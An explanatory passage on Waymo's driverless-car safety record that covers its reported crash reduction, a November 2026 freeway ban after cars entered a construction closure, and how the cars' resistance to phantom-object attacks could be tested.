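Driverless cars have nobody on board to press the accelerator, so their record matters more here. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and on 18 November its cars were still running only on city streets. While the pause lasts, an attacker cannot target a driverless Waymo on a highway.

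The cars in the closure drove on when they should have stopped, which is the opposite mistake to phantom braking. If Waymo corrects this by making its cars stop more readily for cones and barriers, they might also stop more readily for false ones.

The 82 percent figure doesn't measure resistance to attack, because almost nobody was trying to fool the cars. Since it counts injuries, a needless stop on an empty street would not affect it either.

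A direct test would need far fewer miles. If a developer staged 300 phantom attacks at highway speed on a closed road and the car never braked dangerously, the rule of thumb used for false alarms would put the true failure rate against those attacks below about 1 percent.
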